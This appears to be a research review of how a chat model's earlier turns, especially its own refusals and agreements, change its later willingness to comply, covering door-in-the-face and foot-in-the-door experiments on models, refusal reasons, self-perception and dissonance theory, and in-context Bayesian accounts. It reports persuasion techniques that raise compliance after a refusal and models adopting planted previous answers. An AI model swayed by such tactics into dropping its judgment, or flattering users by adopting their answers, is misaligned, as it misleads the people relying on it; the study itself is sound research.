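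When Jordan kept only the conversations with a clean refusal and compared each request with its own direct rate, Opus 5 still gained 33.7 points, or 27.0 if every conversation counts equally. The gain is larger than the difference between 42.3% and 29.3%, presumably because Opus 5 refused the larger version most often on subjects where it was also unlikely to answer the small one. This comparison is less reliable than the full one because the model's behaviour determined which conversations were kept. The correction makes little difference for most of the other models.

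### A no that does not simply carry over

The simplest account of precedent is that a model repeats its earlier decision to comply or refuse. If this account were complete, answering a harmless question would either raise compliance with the final request or leave it unchanged. Refusing a larger version of that request would lower compliance more than refusing something unrelated, because the larger version is closer to the final request.

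None of this holds across the nine models. Answering the harmless question lowered compliance on all of them, by 17.8 points on average. Four models became more willing after the larger version. All nine complied more often after refusing the related request than after refusing the unrelated one, by 0.7 to 22.8 points, and the difference was statistically clear on seven. Even Haiku 4.5, which became less willing overall, agreed about 13% of the time after refusing the related request and almost never after refusing the unrelated one.

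The drop after a harmless question may depend more on these particular requests than on the model having agreed earlier, since it did not appear when Jordan repeated the test with requests from public benchmarks. After a sober factual exchange, an unsupported verdict on a company might seem out of place, but Jordan did not test this explanation.

The simple account still has some support. An unrelated refusal lowered compliance on five models, by 11.8 to 30.5 points. It also changed the subject, which may explain some of the drop, and there was no condition with a harmless question on an unrelated subject to check this. On Opus 5 and Opus 4.5, an unrelated refusal raised compliance by 16.8 and 10.7 points, so a little over 40% of their door-in-the-face gain remained even when the user had conceded nothing. Jordan suggests that a modest request looks reasonable by contrast after the model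 has declined something extreme, which is also one of the explanations proposed for people.

Reciprocity alone cannot explain the pattern either, because refusals also changed most models' behavior when no concession followed. The models that became less willing also showed no sign of having noticed a trick, since none of the 5,400 replies in the door-in-the-face condition mentions a persuasion tactic.

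An earlier refusal also doesn't simply have the opposite effect of an earlier agreement. Meincke and colleagues' commitment prompts raised GPT-5 mini's compliance by 33.1 points, while a refusal followed by a smaller request changed it by 5.2 points, which was not statistically significant. Measurements inside open models in *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) suggest a similar complication. After instruction tuning, a model's own earlier answer pushed its next answer in the opposite direction on more questions than before tuning.

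### The scope of a refusal

Jordan proposes that a model continues the policy its refusal stated. A refusal usually comes with a reason that covers some requests but not others. The model can grant the smaller request without contradicting itself if the reason doesn't cover it; otherwise, the model refuses again.

A smaller request can succeed when the reason for refusing the larger one doesn't apply to it. Suppose a user asks for joke resignation letters in the names of everyone in the office, is refused, and then asks for just one. If the assistant refused because it doesn't know all these people well enough to imitate them, it can still write one generic letter. If it refused because it won't impersonate real people, the same reason rules out the single letter.

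Jordan's 60 requests seem to belong with the second kind of refusal. Two AI coding agents read refusals of the small request without seeing the experiment's results. They classed 53 of the 60 as epistemic, meaning that the model said it lacked the knowledge to answer. There was no refusal in which both agents found an objection that answering would be wrong. A model that declines to rank all advertising agencies because nobody could do so objectively has not ruled out naming one as a matter of opinion.

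However, the coding agents read refusals that the models gave when the user asked the small question directly. The proposal depends on the reasons the models gave for refusing the larger version, since those are in the transcript when the small request arrives, and Jordan did not code them. In the larger version, the user also demands that the model insult anyone who disagrees, so some of those refusals may well have been about the insult. The small request would then also fall outside the scope of those refusals, but for a different reason.

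Jordan uses scope only to explain the advantage of a related refusal over an unrelated one, which all nine models showed. In Jordan's account, whether a model ends up above or below its direct rate depends on how its model family reacts to having refused anything at all. This reaction has no explanation yet.

If the proposal is right, a model's past refusal does inform its next answer, and it conveys something more specific than "I am unwilling". But Jordan inferred the mechanism from behaviour alone. Every refusal in the experiment was also the model's own, so the results cannot show whether a model would follow the same reason just as readily if someone else had stated it.

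### When the user wants something usable

The proposal implies that asking for less should not help when the model objects to the thing itself. In a relevant test with public benchmarks, Jordan gave six models 7,664 prompts from ten collections. Jordan excluded the openly harmful group and kept the refused prompts that the same model sometimes answered and sometimes refused on further attempts, which left 399 pairs of a model and a request. Most of the refused prompts asked for something the user could act on, such as instructions, code or a message to send. Another coding agent read 20 refusals of benchmark prompts and found that the model objected to the act itself in all of them.

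No model gained significantly from the technique on these requests. Opus 5 did 13.3 points worse than when asked directly, though with only 30 requests the true change could be anywhere from a fall of 33 points to a rise of 7. The lack of a gain fits the proposal, but the two sets of requests also differ in subject, wording and other ways, so the reason for refusing may not explain the difference in results. Before the main experiment, Jordan registered a prediction that Opus 5 would shift on epistemic refusals but not on moral ones. The 60 requests could not test this because none of them clearly drew a moral refusal.

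One result from the benchmark test is harder to reconcile with the idea that a smaller version of a request inherits the refusal. If it did, models should do worse after refusing the larger version than after refusing something else, but they did 9.5 points better. Some of this advantage came from conversations in which the model had not refused the larger version, and once Jordan removed those, no single model showed a clear difference. The "unrelated" refusals also came from the same category of request, so their reasons may also have covered the final request. Even so, the results show no sign of the extra penalty expected after refusing the larger version.

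Jordan then had models rewrite 265 of the requests for usable content as requests for an explanation of the same topic, and gave each tested model its rewritten requests four times each. The tested models never refused 263 of the 265. If the rewriting had made no difference, they would still have answered about 29 all four times, because they sometimes answered the original requests.

This is the largest effect in the study, but it is only indirect evidence about scope, because the conversations contained no refusal before the rewritten requests. The result shows which requests these models grant and which they refuse, and a model that grants requests for explanations will do so whether or not it consults its own past refusal. Jordan also did not include a control that changed the wording but still asked for something usable.

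A closer test compares the two types of request after a refusal, using requests from six models that Jordan had set aside for this purpose. The technique raised compliance by 20.5 points when the user wanted an opinion or explanation and lowered it by 11.7 points when the user wanted something usable. But each model answered only once per condition. A more careful run on Haiku 4.5, with ten repeats, gave a rise of 11.2 points and a fall of 8.4, neither distinguishable from zero. The direction of the effects agrees with the proposal, but their size is uncertain.

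### Offers the model made itself

Many refusals end with an offer to do something else. If models read their earlier turns as evidence of what they are willing to do, such an offer should matter a great deal, because it states directly what the model will still do. For example, if a model declines to rank all the agencies but offers to name one it has doubts about, a user who then asks for one name is asking for something the model has already offered.

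The technique's success depended more on what the user wanted and whether the model had really refused the larger version than on whether the refusal ended with an offer that covered the smaller request. Considered alone, such a matching offer was associated with 5.3 times the odds of success. In a statistical analysis that included all three factors, its odds ratio fell to 1.27, which is indistinguishable from no effect, while the ratios for the other two were around 20. In the five cases where a matching offer preceded a request for something usable, the technique failed every time.

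Jordan infers that the offer may be a sign that the model was ready to grant the request anyway. That seems right on this evidence, although the joint model uses only 52 cases, too few to rule out a moderate effect of the offer. The result still counts somewhat against the idea that models consult what their earlier turns said. Jordan suggests planting the same refusal with and without an offer, which would settle the question better than more data of this kind.

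### The reasons models give

If the reason sets the scope, it matters what reasons models usually give. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sorted the refusals of 16 models to 200 harmful prompts. They distinguish four kinds:

- Ethics-based refusals (70%) object that the act is harmful, illegal or otherwise wrong.
- Bare refusals (23%) give no reason.
- Policy-based refusals (6%) appeal to the model's own rules or guidelines.
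- Capacity-based refusals (1%) claim that the model is unable to help, because it lacks the knowledge or tools, or because it has no feelings or personal views.

GPT-5.5 assigned the labels, and it matched the human coders on 72 of 77 refusals. Under the coding rules, a refusal that gave several reasons was generally labeled by the one closest to the words of refusal, so the percentages don't show some mixed cases. The reasons also varied by model. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals, while GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its own.

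Jordan's main result depends on epistemic refusals, which are the rarest kind, partly because Li and colleagues used harmful prompts, while Jordan's 60 requests are merely awkward. For harmful requests, though, the scope proposal implies that asking for less should seldom work, since an objection to the act usually applies to a smaller version too. The benchmark results are consistent with this. Bare refusals are harder to classify because they give no reason, so the model would have to infer the scope from the refused request alone.

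Capacity-based refusals also suggest a reason why model families might react differently to the same request. A model that says "I don't have the data to rank these companies" can still offer an opinion, while one that says "I don't have opinions" has ruled out the small request along with the large one. If Gemini 3.1 Pro tends to say it has no opinions and Opus 5 tends to say it lacks data, the scope of the stated reason could explain part of the difference that Jordan attributes to family. Nobody has compared their refusals in this way, though the texts needed to do so already exist.

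A side result in Kim and Kim (2026), *Refuse without Refusal*, casts some doubt on how much a stated reason narrows a refusal. Kim and Kim gave small base models (models without chat training) a few example exchanges, two of which dealt with harmful requests. They then asked harmless questions that sounded dangerous, such as how to blow up a balloon. Llama-3.1-8B answered 83% of the harmless questions when the examples explained the danger without saying "I can't help with that", 61% when they contained only the refusing phrase, and 59% when they contained both. Mistral-7B showed the same pattern.

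So a reason did not narrow the refusal once the refusing phrase was there. That is a problem for the scope proposal, because Li and colleagues found that 90% of refusals contain an explicit no. However, the examples concerned other requests, and a base model may copy their style, whereas a chat model has been trained to take part in a conversation. Reasons had more influence when Kim and Kim used them in training. Llama-3.1-8B answered 75% of the harmless questions after training on reasons that named the specific act, compared with 63% after training on generic reasons.

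## Would self-perception or dissonance explain the effect?

The scope explanation depends on the reason the model gave for refusing. Social psychologists have two broader theories of how people's past acts change their later attitudes, and researchers have applied both to language models. In cognitive dissonance theory, people change an attitude to relieve the discomfort of a conflict between their acts and beliefs. In self-perception theory, people infer their own attitudes partly from what they have done, much as they would infer a stranger's. The idea that a model reads its earlier turns as evidence of what it is willing to do is close to self-perception theory applied to a machine.

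### One dollar or twenty

In Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, published in 1957, two thoughts are dissonant if one implies the opposite of the other, as with "I smoke" and "smoking kills". The rational response would be to quit, but Mahzarin Banaji, a psychologist at Harvard, says in Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* (2025) that smokers are more likely to find fault with the evidence or think of a grandmother who has chain-smoked to age 90. People can't change a past act, so they tend to change their attitude instead.

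Festinger and James Carlsmith tested this in 1959. They had Stanford students spend an hour on dull tasks such as turning pegs, then paid some of them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. Later, everyone rated the tasks on a scale from −5 to +5. Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, give the average ratings as 1.35 for students paid $1, −0.05 for those paid $20, and −0.45 for a control group that told no lie.

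If money made people feel better about the task, $20 should have done so more than $1. Festinger and Carlsmith argued that $20 was a good enough reason to lie, so those students had little conflict to resolve. The students who got $1 lacked a good enough reason, and they reduced the conflict by deciding that the task had not been so bad.

Later experimenters mostly varied choice instead of money. In the usual version, which psychologists call induced compliance, participants write an essay against their own view. The experimenter reminds half of them that they are free to decline and tells the other half to write. Only those who feel free should experience dissonance, because the others can attribute the essay to the instruction. FORRT's *Cognitive Dissonance*, a summary from a group that promotes reproducible research, describes choice as the feature that came to distinguish dissonance from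 other explanations.

### Bem's observer

In 1967, Daryl Bem explained the same results without assuming that the students felt any discomfort. Suppose an onlooker hears a student say that turning pegs was fun. The onlooker may believe a student who was paid $1 to say so, but learns almost nothing about the student's attitude if the payment was $20. Bem proposed that the students judged themselves in the same way. To support this, he described the experiment to people who had not taken part and asked them to guess a student's attitude. They too gave higher ratings for the student who had received $1.

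In a fuller account of the theory in 1972, Bem added the condition that people rely on their behaviour when their internal cues are weak or ambiguous. To that extent, they are in the same position as an outside observer. Someone with a toothache, by contrast, can tell that they are in pain without observing their own behaviour.

Like Bem's observer, a chat model has only the transcript of the conversation, which any onlooker could also read. But training has already given the model dispositions to accept or refuse requests. If these work like strong internal cues, the model need not infer its policy from the transcript. Self-perception should then matter mainly for requests where training left no strong disposition either way.

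### A small favour first

Psychologists often use self-perception to explain the foot-in-the-door effect, which Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser demonstrated in 1966. They telephoned women in Palo Alto and asked whether five or six men could spend two hours going through their cupboards to list household products. Of the women who received only this request, 22.2% agreed. Of those who had answered a few questions about soap three days earlier, 52.8% agreed. Of those who had agreed to answer the questions but were never asked them, 33.3% agreed to the visit.

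In a second experiment, Freedman and Fraser asked people to put a large, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign on their front lawn. Of those who had received no earlier request, 16.7% agreed, compared with 76.0% of those who had already agreed to display a small sign about safe driving. About 47% of people who had earlier signed a petition about keeping California beautiful also agreed, even though the cause, the task and the person asking had all changed. Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who agree to a small favour may start to think of themselves as the kind of person who does such things.

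That last group most resembles a model that becomes more willing to comply after agreeing to an unrelated request. A changed view of oneself can explain why signing a petition about scenery makes people more likely to accept a road-safety sign. Habit or shared subject matter can't easily explain this. A 2024 paper about getting past models' safeguards was the first to apply self-perception theory to model compliance.

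### How psychologists tried to separate the theories

Since both theories predict the one-dollar result, measuring attitudes alone could not settle the dispute. Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper tested whether discomfort played any part. In their 1974 experiment, students took a harmless pill and then wrote an essay against their own view. Some were told that the pill would make them tense, some that it would relax them, and some that it would do neither. Among students who had chosen freely to write the essay, those who expected no effect from the pill changed their attitudes. Those who expected it to make them tense, and so could blame their tension on it, hardly changed at all, and those who expected it to relax them changed most. If the students had only been inferring their attitudes from their behaviour, their beliefs about the pill should not have mattered.

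Fazio, Zanna and Cooper proposed in 1977 that self-perception explains attitude change when people depart slightly from their own view, and that dissonance explains it when they clearly contradict that view. In their experiment, students argued either for a position they found acceptable, though not their favourite, or for one they rejected. Some students could blame any unease on the booth where they were writing. Having the booth to blame removed the attitude change only among students who had defended a position they rejected. Psychologists later accepted roughly this division, according to *A theoretical review of the Proteus effect*, a survey of research on how avatars influence their users.

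Language models have no agreed counterpart to the tension in these experiments. A researcher could tell a model that some setting will make it feel tense, but the model would only produce more text, and the researcher would have no independent sign of arousal to compare it with. So the test that best separated the theories in people can't be used on models, and studies of models have had to rely on authorship and choice instead.

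### The choice effect in a large replication

The choice effect is less secure than textbooks suggest. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) reports results from the essay experiment with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. Some participants wrote against their own view after a reminder that they were free to decline, some did so under instruction, and some freely wrote a neutral essay. Attitudes did not differ significantly between the free and the instructed groups. But people who had argued against their own view ended up closer to the position they had defended than people who had written the neutral essay.

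This was a surprise because two meta-analyses had put the induced-compliance effect at a Cohen's d of 0.51 and 0.81. Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. The 1983 experiment that Vaidis and colleagues took as their model had reported a d of 2.40, from ten people per condition.

Critics replied that the instructed participants had rated their freedom near the middle of the scale, so they may have felt free enough to experience dissonance. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), who were members of the replication team, answered in *When Replication Fails* that the instructed groups in nine earlier studies had felt even freer, and that psychologists had counted those results as support for the theory. In a reanalysis, other psychologists found that participants who felt freer about the essay also changed their attitudes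 more. Sleegers and colleagues point out that people with strong views might both resist change and feel less free, which would produce the same correlation. They do not claim to have refuted dissonance theory.

The experiments that separated the two theories were also small. Sleegers and colleagues count ten participants per condition in Zanna and Cooper's experiment and eight in Fazio, Zanna and Cooper's. The division between small departures and clear contradictions is a reasonable hypothesis to test on a model, but it is not an established fact about people.

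### What each account predicts for a model

Suppose the model has written the joke out-of-office reply in a colleague's name, and the user now asks for the resignation letter. If self-perception is at work, the model takes the joke reply as a sign that it doesn't mind office pranks. This should happen mainly if the model had no clear stance on pranks before, and less if the user had insisted on the reply, because the insistence would explain why the model wrote it.

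Dissonance requires almost the opposite starting point. The model would have to be firmly against impersonating people and have written the reply anyway, though no one ordered it to. It would then soften its objection to match what it had done.

Two other accounts don't require a theory of attitudes. A model might continue the pattern in the transcript, or, after a refusal, apply whatever reason was stated in the refusal. The table compares all four accounts.

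| Account | When an earlier answer should matter most | If someone else gave that answer | If the user forced that answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-perception | The model has no clear stance | Much smaller effect | Smaller effect |
| Cognitive dissonance | The answer contradicts a firm stance | Much smaller effect | Smaller effect |
| Pattern continuation | The new request resembles the earlier one | About the same effect | About the same effect |
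| Scope of a refusal | The stated reason clearly covers the new request or clearly doesn't | About the same, if the model treats the reason as a general rule | No clear prediction |

Existing results on refusals do little to distinguish between these accounts. The rise in compliance from 47% to 83% after an easier question of the same kind fits both self-perception and pattern continuation. The 23-point gap on ambiguous security questions would support self-perception if earlier answers had less influence on benign questions, about which the models were more settled. But compliance on the benign questions was too close to 100% to test this.

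A better test is to vary whether the model wrote the earlier turns and whether it had a choice, since this separates self-perception and dissonance from pattern continuation. Researchers have varied both, but in experiments on opinions and moral judgments, not refusals.

### GPT-4o writes about Putin

The best-known of these experiments, reported in *Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025), adapts the essay task to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The researchers asked it for 1,050 essays in all. In the first study, GPT-4o wrote a favourable essay about Vladimir Putin in 50 conversations, an unfavourable one in another 50, and an essay about the normal distribution in the other 50. The researchers then announced an unrelated task and told GPT-4o to answer from its broad knowledge and not from the essay. It rated Putin on four seven-point questions, including his overall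 leadership and his impact on Russia.

Compared with the control essay, the favourable essay still raised the ratings (d = 2.16) and the unfavourable essay lowered them (d = 1.80). Lehr and colleagues recognised that this could be what they call a context window effect, in which positive text makes further positive text more likely. They reasoned that such an effect should not depend on whether GPT-4o had chosen to write the essay.

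The researchers ran a second study with 900 conversations. In half of them, they told GPT-4o that it could freely choose which essay to write, but that they already had plenty of one kind and would find the other more useful. In the other half, they demanded a particular essay. With the supposed choice, the effect of the favourable essay rose from a d of 2.01 to 2.75, and that of the unfavourable essay from 1.37 to 1.83.

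The effect of choice does not seem to come from GPT-4o writing more persuasive essays when it had a choice. Lehr and colleagues had Claude 3.5 rate the second study's 600 Putin essays for quality and for how positive they were about Putin. Controlling for these ratings did not noticeably reduce the effect. They conclude that GPT-4o has "some functional analog to the human sense of self", but say the results do not show consciousness or free will.

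The choice effect is the most interesting part of the study, but about three quarters of the shift in ratings appeared even when GPT-4o had no choice about which essay to write. On the researchers' standardised scale, the favourable essay moved ratings by 0.95 without a choice and 1.24 with one, and the unfavourable essay by 0.81 and 1.09 (calculated here from the reported averages). Lehr and colleagues accept that context effects may account for the shift without a choice. They also call such a shift atypical of people, but the 39-laboratory replication found one in people and found no significant effect of choice, so GPT-4o fits the textbook account of human behaviour better than the replication's participants did.

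The effect sizes are hard to compare with human ones. Lehr and colleagues call them enormous, but Cohen's d divides the difference between average answers by the spread of the answers. Running one model 150 times is more like asking one person 150 times than asking 150 people. Answers from a single source tend to vary less, which makes d larger for the same difference in averages.

Self-perception also explains the result more easily than dissonance does, because an essay that matches the writer's existing view can still serve as evidence of an attitude. A writer who already thinks badly of Putin does not contradict that view by criticising him, so dissonance should at most explain the shift after the favourable essay. Yet the unfavourable essay moved GPT-4o's view nearly as far, and choice enlarged that shift by a similar proportion. Dissonance could explain both shifts only if GPT-4o firmly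 held that Putin's record was mixed. Lehr and colleagues used the broader term "cognitive consistency" in the title of their preprint and "cognitive dissonance" in the journal version, although their experiments do not separate the two theories.

### Does it matter who wrote the essay?

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, object that every effect on a model's output works through its context window, so the context window is not an alternative to the selfhood explanation. The choice condition is worded differently from the command, and small changes in wording often have large and unintuitive effects on models. They see no evidence that this change is special.

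They also repeated the first study three times, varying whether GPT-4o wrote the essay or the user's message contained it. One version used the chat interface, another used the developer interface, and the last put the whole exchange in a single message, with labels showing who had written each part. GPT-4o's ratings followed the essay in every condition, including those where the user had supplied all the text.

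This shows that an essay can influence a model that didn't write it. Authorship could still make a difference, because an effect can appear in every condition and be larger in some. A user's essay can also influence the model in other ways, for example by suggesting that the user admires Putin and wants agreement. Cummins and colleagues varied authorship, while the argument for selfhood was based on choice. In their *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025), Lehr and colleagues say they only ever claimed that the model mimics human dissonance, and they offer new data that they believe invalidate the critics' evidence.

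Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, tested the effect of authorship more directly, using answers with almost no content. They gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas, each with a seven-point scale running from one option to the other. They recorded each model's preferred answer, then presented the dilemma again with a different answer, which they described as the previous answer of the model itself, the user or another AI. A model counted as adopting the planted answer if it now gave that answer a higher probability than its original answer.

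GPT-4o adopted the planted answer 91% of the time when it was attributed to GPT-4o itself, 44% when it was attributed to the user, and 17% when it was attributed to another AI. Self-perception predicts these differences, but plain pattern continuation does not, since the number on the scale was the same each time. The differences are also compatible with the results of Cummins and colleagues, because an essay full of arguments can sway a model regardless of who wrote it, while a bare number has little influence apart from its source.

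However, the wording of the prompt makes the result less clear. The planted answer appeared in a line such as "Note that your previous answer was" followed by a number. In a smaller test on 20 dilemmas, Wang and Koch tried the line with and without "Note that" and "your". GPT-4o adopted 80.6% of the planted answers with both, 24.2% with only "your", 13.3% with only "Note that" and 10.8% with neither. If GPT-4o had recognised the answer as its own and drawn a conclusion from it, "your" alone should have produced most of the effect. It may instead have treated the whole line as an instruction to stay consistent. Qwen-3.7-Max, a newer model, fits self-perception better, with 35.8% for only "your" and 10.0% for neither.

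The effect is also much weaker in most newer models. The five that Wang and Koch class as newer adopted between 12% and 42% of the planted answers when these were presented as their own. This was 5 to 27 points more than when the answers were presented as another AI's, with the smallest difference in GPT-5.4. Wang and Koch link the decline to training against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, but they did not test this. Whatever the cause, results from GPT-4o are a poor guide to how strongly current models respond to such labels.

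Wang and Koch then argued for the model's original answer to test whether it would keep the one it had adopted. GPT-4o kept about a quarter of its adopted answers, and the share was almost the same for all three sources. This fits poorly with both theories, because an answer that had become part of the model's view of itself should be harder to dislodge than one taken from another AI. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because GPT-4o rarely adopted another AI's answer, and the few it did adopt may be the ones it was least likely to reject in the first place.

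These planted answers were descriptions in the user's message, not assistant turns. An earlier answer in a real transcript has the assistant's role marker and usually appears in full, so the effect could be quite different in size. A moral rating also differs from a decision to comply, which depends partly on refusal training.

### Agents with a theory written into them

Matyas and colleagues built simulated people that followed a particular theory and put them through the classic experiments, rather than asking whether a language model itself shows attitude change. Each simulated person, or actor, had a personality and a set of memories, and a small Google model called Gemma 2 wrote its thoughts and actions.

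The Festinger actor listed its attitudes, beliefs and recent acts, looked for conflicts among them and chose a way to resolve any that mattered. The Bem actor asked what kind of person it was, what kind of situation it was in, and what such a person would do there. The Aronson actor followed a variant of dissonance theory in which only threats to one's image as a moral and competent person cause dissonance. The Minimal actor had no theory.

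One experiment asked actors to rate household products, choose one to keep and rate them all again. People typically come to like a product more after choosing it over another they liked about equally. The Festinger, Aronson and Bem actors raised their ratings of the chosen product by 1.18, 1.55 and 1.45 points on an eight-point scale, and the Minimal actor by 0.20. In another experiment, the experimenter told actors that they would have to eat a dead worm, left them to wait, and then offered to let them measure it instead. Between 60% and 86% of the Festinger, Aronson and Bem actors still ate the worm, but the Minimal actor never did.

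Matyas and colleagues say that the Minimal actor showed no attitude change in any condition, but their figures for the peg-turning experiment do not quite support this. The actor rated the task 1.15 after a $5 payment, 1.33 after a $200 payment and 0.40 in the control condition, where it didn't have to call the task enjoyable. It didn't show the effect Festinger and Carlsmith found, in which a smaller payment changes attitudes more. But it rated the task higher after agreeing to praise it than in the control condition, and the difference is at least four times its standard error. Pattern continuation would predict roughly this result, since the actor's memory now contained the claim that the task was enjoyable.

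The Minimal actor is only weak evidence about chat models in general. Gemma 2 is much smaller than GPT-4o, and it described a fictional participant in the third person, so the past acts were not its own answers. Matyas and colleagues distinguish their work from studies of whether models show human biases.

The other actors' success also needs careful interpretation, because Matyas and colleagues adjusted the theory-driven actors and their surroundings until the known effects appeared. Early actors enjoyed turning pegs as a form of mindfulness, so the researchers gave them a memory of finding it tedious. Others objected to the worm on grounds of animal or research ethics. The Festinger actor was also told explicitly that people usually rationalise completed acts. The results show that a language model can act out either theory when its instructions include that theory, but not that it does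 so without those instructions.

### What a behavioural match can show

The actors also show how little we can infer about a mechanism from a matching result. One actor looked for conflict and another only asked what kind of person it was, yet both produced the same pattern in all three experiments. An observer who saw only the ratings could not have told the two actors apart. GPT-4o's ratings of Putin likewise leave the mechanism uncertain.

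Behaviour is especially weak evidence of felt conflict. Language models learn from text by people, who often defend what they have freely chosen and make excuses for what they did under orders. A model could reproduce this difference because it is common in the training text, without feeling any discomfort. Lehr and colleagues similarly describe their results as a kind of emergent mimicry. In people, the evidence for discomfort came from the pill and booth experiments, and no one has an equivalent for a model.

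Self-perception theory requires only the more modest claim that the model has a self-model, meaning that it keeps some estimate of its own policy, updates it from its past answers and uses it for the next one. If another assistant's yes had the same effect as the model's own, that would be evidence against this claim. Wang and Koch found a difference between the two, which is harder to interpret because it could also arise if the model had learned that people expect it to be consistent with whatever a user calls its previous answer.

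An experiment on refusals could narrow down the explanation by varying both authorship and outside pressure. The model would see the same answer agreeing to a request, presented as either its own or another assistant's, and given after the user had either asked normally or insisted. Self-perception predicts that insistence should weaken the effect of the model's own answer, because the pressure explains why the model agreed. A rule of staying consistent with previous answers gives no reason to expect this, since an answer given under pressure is still a previous answer.

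## Can in-context learning explain it without a self?

Given the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was", a language model will probably continue with "Polish". It infers the task from the two examples without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. A conversation in which the assistant has agreed to three requests also gives the model examples, here of an assistant saying yes. If the model continues this pattern as it continues the list of nationalities, a precedent gap will appear even if the model has no view of itself. This is the pattern-continuation account, and a Bayesian version of it makes numerical predictions.

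### Inference about a hidden variable

The Bayesian version goes back to Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. A document usually has some property that holds from beginning to end, such as being a collection of short biographies. A model that predicts text well has to infer this property, which Xie and colleagues call a concept, from the words so far. In the simplified notation of later work, the probability of a continuation y after a prompt x is

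p(y | x) = Σ p(y | c) p(c | x), summed over all concepts c

Each concept implies its own prediction, and the model averages these predictions, giving more weight to the concepts that the prompt makes more probable. As examples accumulate, nearly all the weight moves to the concept that fits them.

For refusals, c could be "the assistant in this transcript helps with such things". A transcript in which an assistant writes a joke out-of-office reply in a colleague's name is more likely than most to continue with the same assistant writing a joke resignation letter. The model can predict this just by recognising what kind of transcript it is continuing, without identifying the assistant with itself.

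Xie and colleagues proved that such a predictor approaches the best possible accuracy as the number of examples grows, but only under strong assumptions. They assumed that the training documents come from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are simple random processes whose visible output depends on an unseen state. They also assumed that the language model has learned this mixture perfectly, and that the concept behind the prompt belongs to the mixture and differs enough from the other concepts in it. As *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out, the proof does not cover arbitrary prompts in natural language.

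There is also evidence from models trained on ordinary text. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models sequences from 40 hidden Markov models. They used a linear formula to estimate, from the models' internal activations, the probabilities that an ideal observer of each sequence would assign to the hidden states. The formula explained between 83% and 99% of the variation in these probabilities at the best layer. So language models can track a hidden variable roughly as Bayes' rule requires. However, the sequences were streams of symbols that didn't resemble an assistant deciding whether to help.

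### From examples to log-odds

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, turned the idea into a formula with only two concepts, c and its opposite c′. Bayes' rule gives the odds between them after a prompt x:

p(c | x) / p(c′ | x) = [p(c) / p(c′)] × [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)]

The first bracket is the odds before any examples. The second is how much more probable the examples are if c is true. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the log-odds equal a starting value b plus the evidence from the examples.

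If every example counted equally, the evidence would grow in proportion to their number, N. In practice, later examples add less. Earlier studies had found that a model's error in predicting the nth example falls roughly as a power of n, so Bigelow and colleagues let the nth example contribute A/n^α, where α is between 0 and 1. The sum of these contributions from 1 to N is approximately A·N^(1−α)/(1−α). Writing γ for A/(1−α) gives

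log-odds = b + γ N^(1−α)

An ideal learner that counted every example equally would have an α of zero, so α measures how far the model falls short of that ideal. But a nonzero α could also be sensible, since several answers from the same assistant are not independent evidence.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that b = −3, γ = 2 and α = ½, so that the log-odds are −3 + 2√N. Converting them to probabilities with p = 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds)) gives these results:

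| Compliant turns so far | Log-odds | Chance of complying next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 5% |
| 1 | −1 | 27% |
| 4 | +1 | 73% |
| 9 | +3 | 95% |

The log-odds rise by two from each row to the next, but the probability of complying rises most in the middle. It passes 50% where the log-odds are zero, at N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α)), which is 2.25 here, so the model would probably refuse after two compliant turns and probably comply after three. Behaviour can change suddenly without a sudden change inside the model, because evidence that builds up smoothly has its largest effect on the probability near 50%.

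### How well the curve fits

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on personas such as narcissism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each question asked the model whether it would say a certain statement. Before the final question, the model received a forged history of up to 128 other questions with the persona's answers, laid out as ordinary user and assistant turns. The persona's answer was yes to half of the questions and no to the other half, so a model could not succeed by repeating one word and had to pick up something more abstract from the examples.

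The researchers also used activation steering, which adds a chosen direction to the model's activations to make it behave more or less like the persona. In the formula, steering adds a constant to b. They fitted four numbers to the results at some steering strengths and predicted the results at the others. The predictions correlated with the models' behaviour at 0.98 for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B and at 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B. The correlation was also 0.98 for the larger Llama-3.1-70B, which adopted the personas after only a few examples. For four personas that the models were already inclined towards, such as having an interest in science, the correlation was 0.87.

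These correlations are high, but the test was not very demanding. The held-out cases used new steering strengths but the same personas, so the formula did not have to predict responses to new personas. The formula also describes averages over many transcripts better than it describes individual transcripts. Bigelow and colleagues assume a counting rule under which a yes and a no would cancel out, but every example in a transcript pointed the same way, so they did not test the rule on mixed histories, which are common in real conversations.

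A good fit is also weak evidence that the model is doing Bayesian inference, because other curves have nearly the same shape. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, compared a Bayesian formula with three others on small models they had trained on artificial data. All four fitted about equally well, with normalised errors between 0.027 and 0.028. The Bayesian formula did better only when the researchers fitted the first 5% of each curve and predicted the rest, with an error of 0.049 against 0.062 for the next-best formula. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) uses almost the same log-odds formula to investigate whether a model is inferring a hidden structure or merely copying recent tokens, so researchers still regard copying as a possible explanation.

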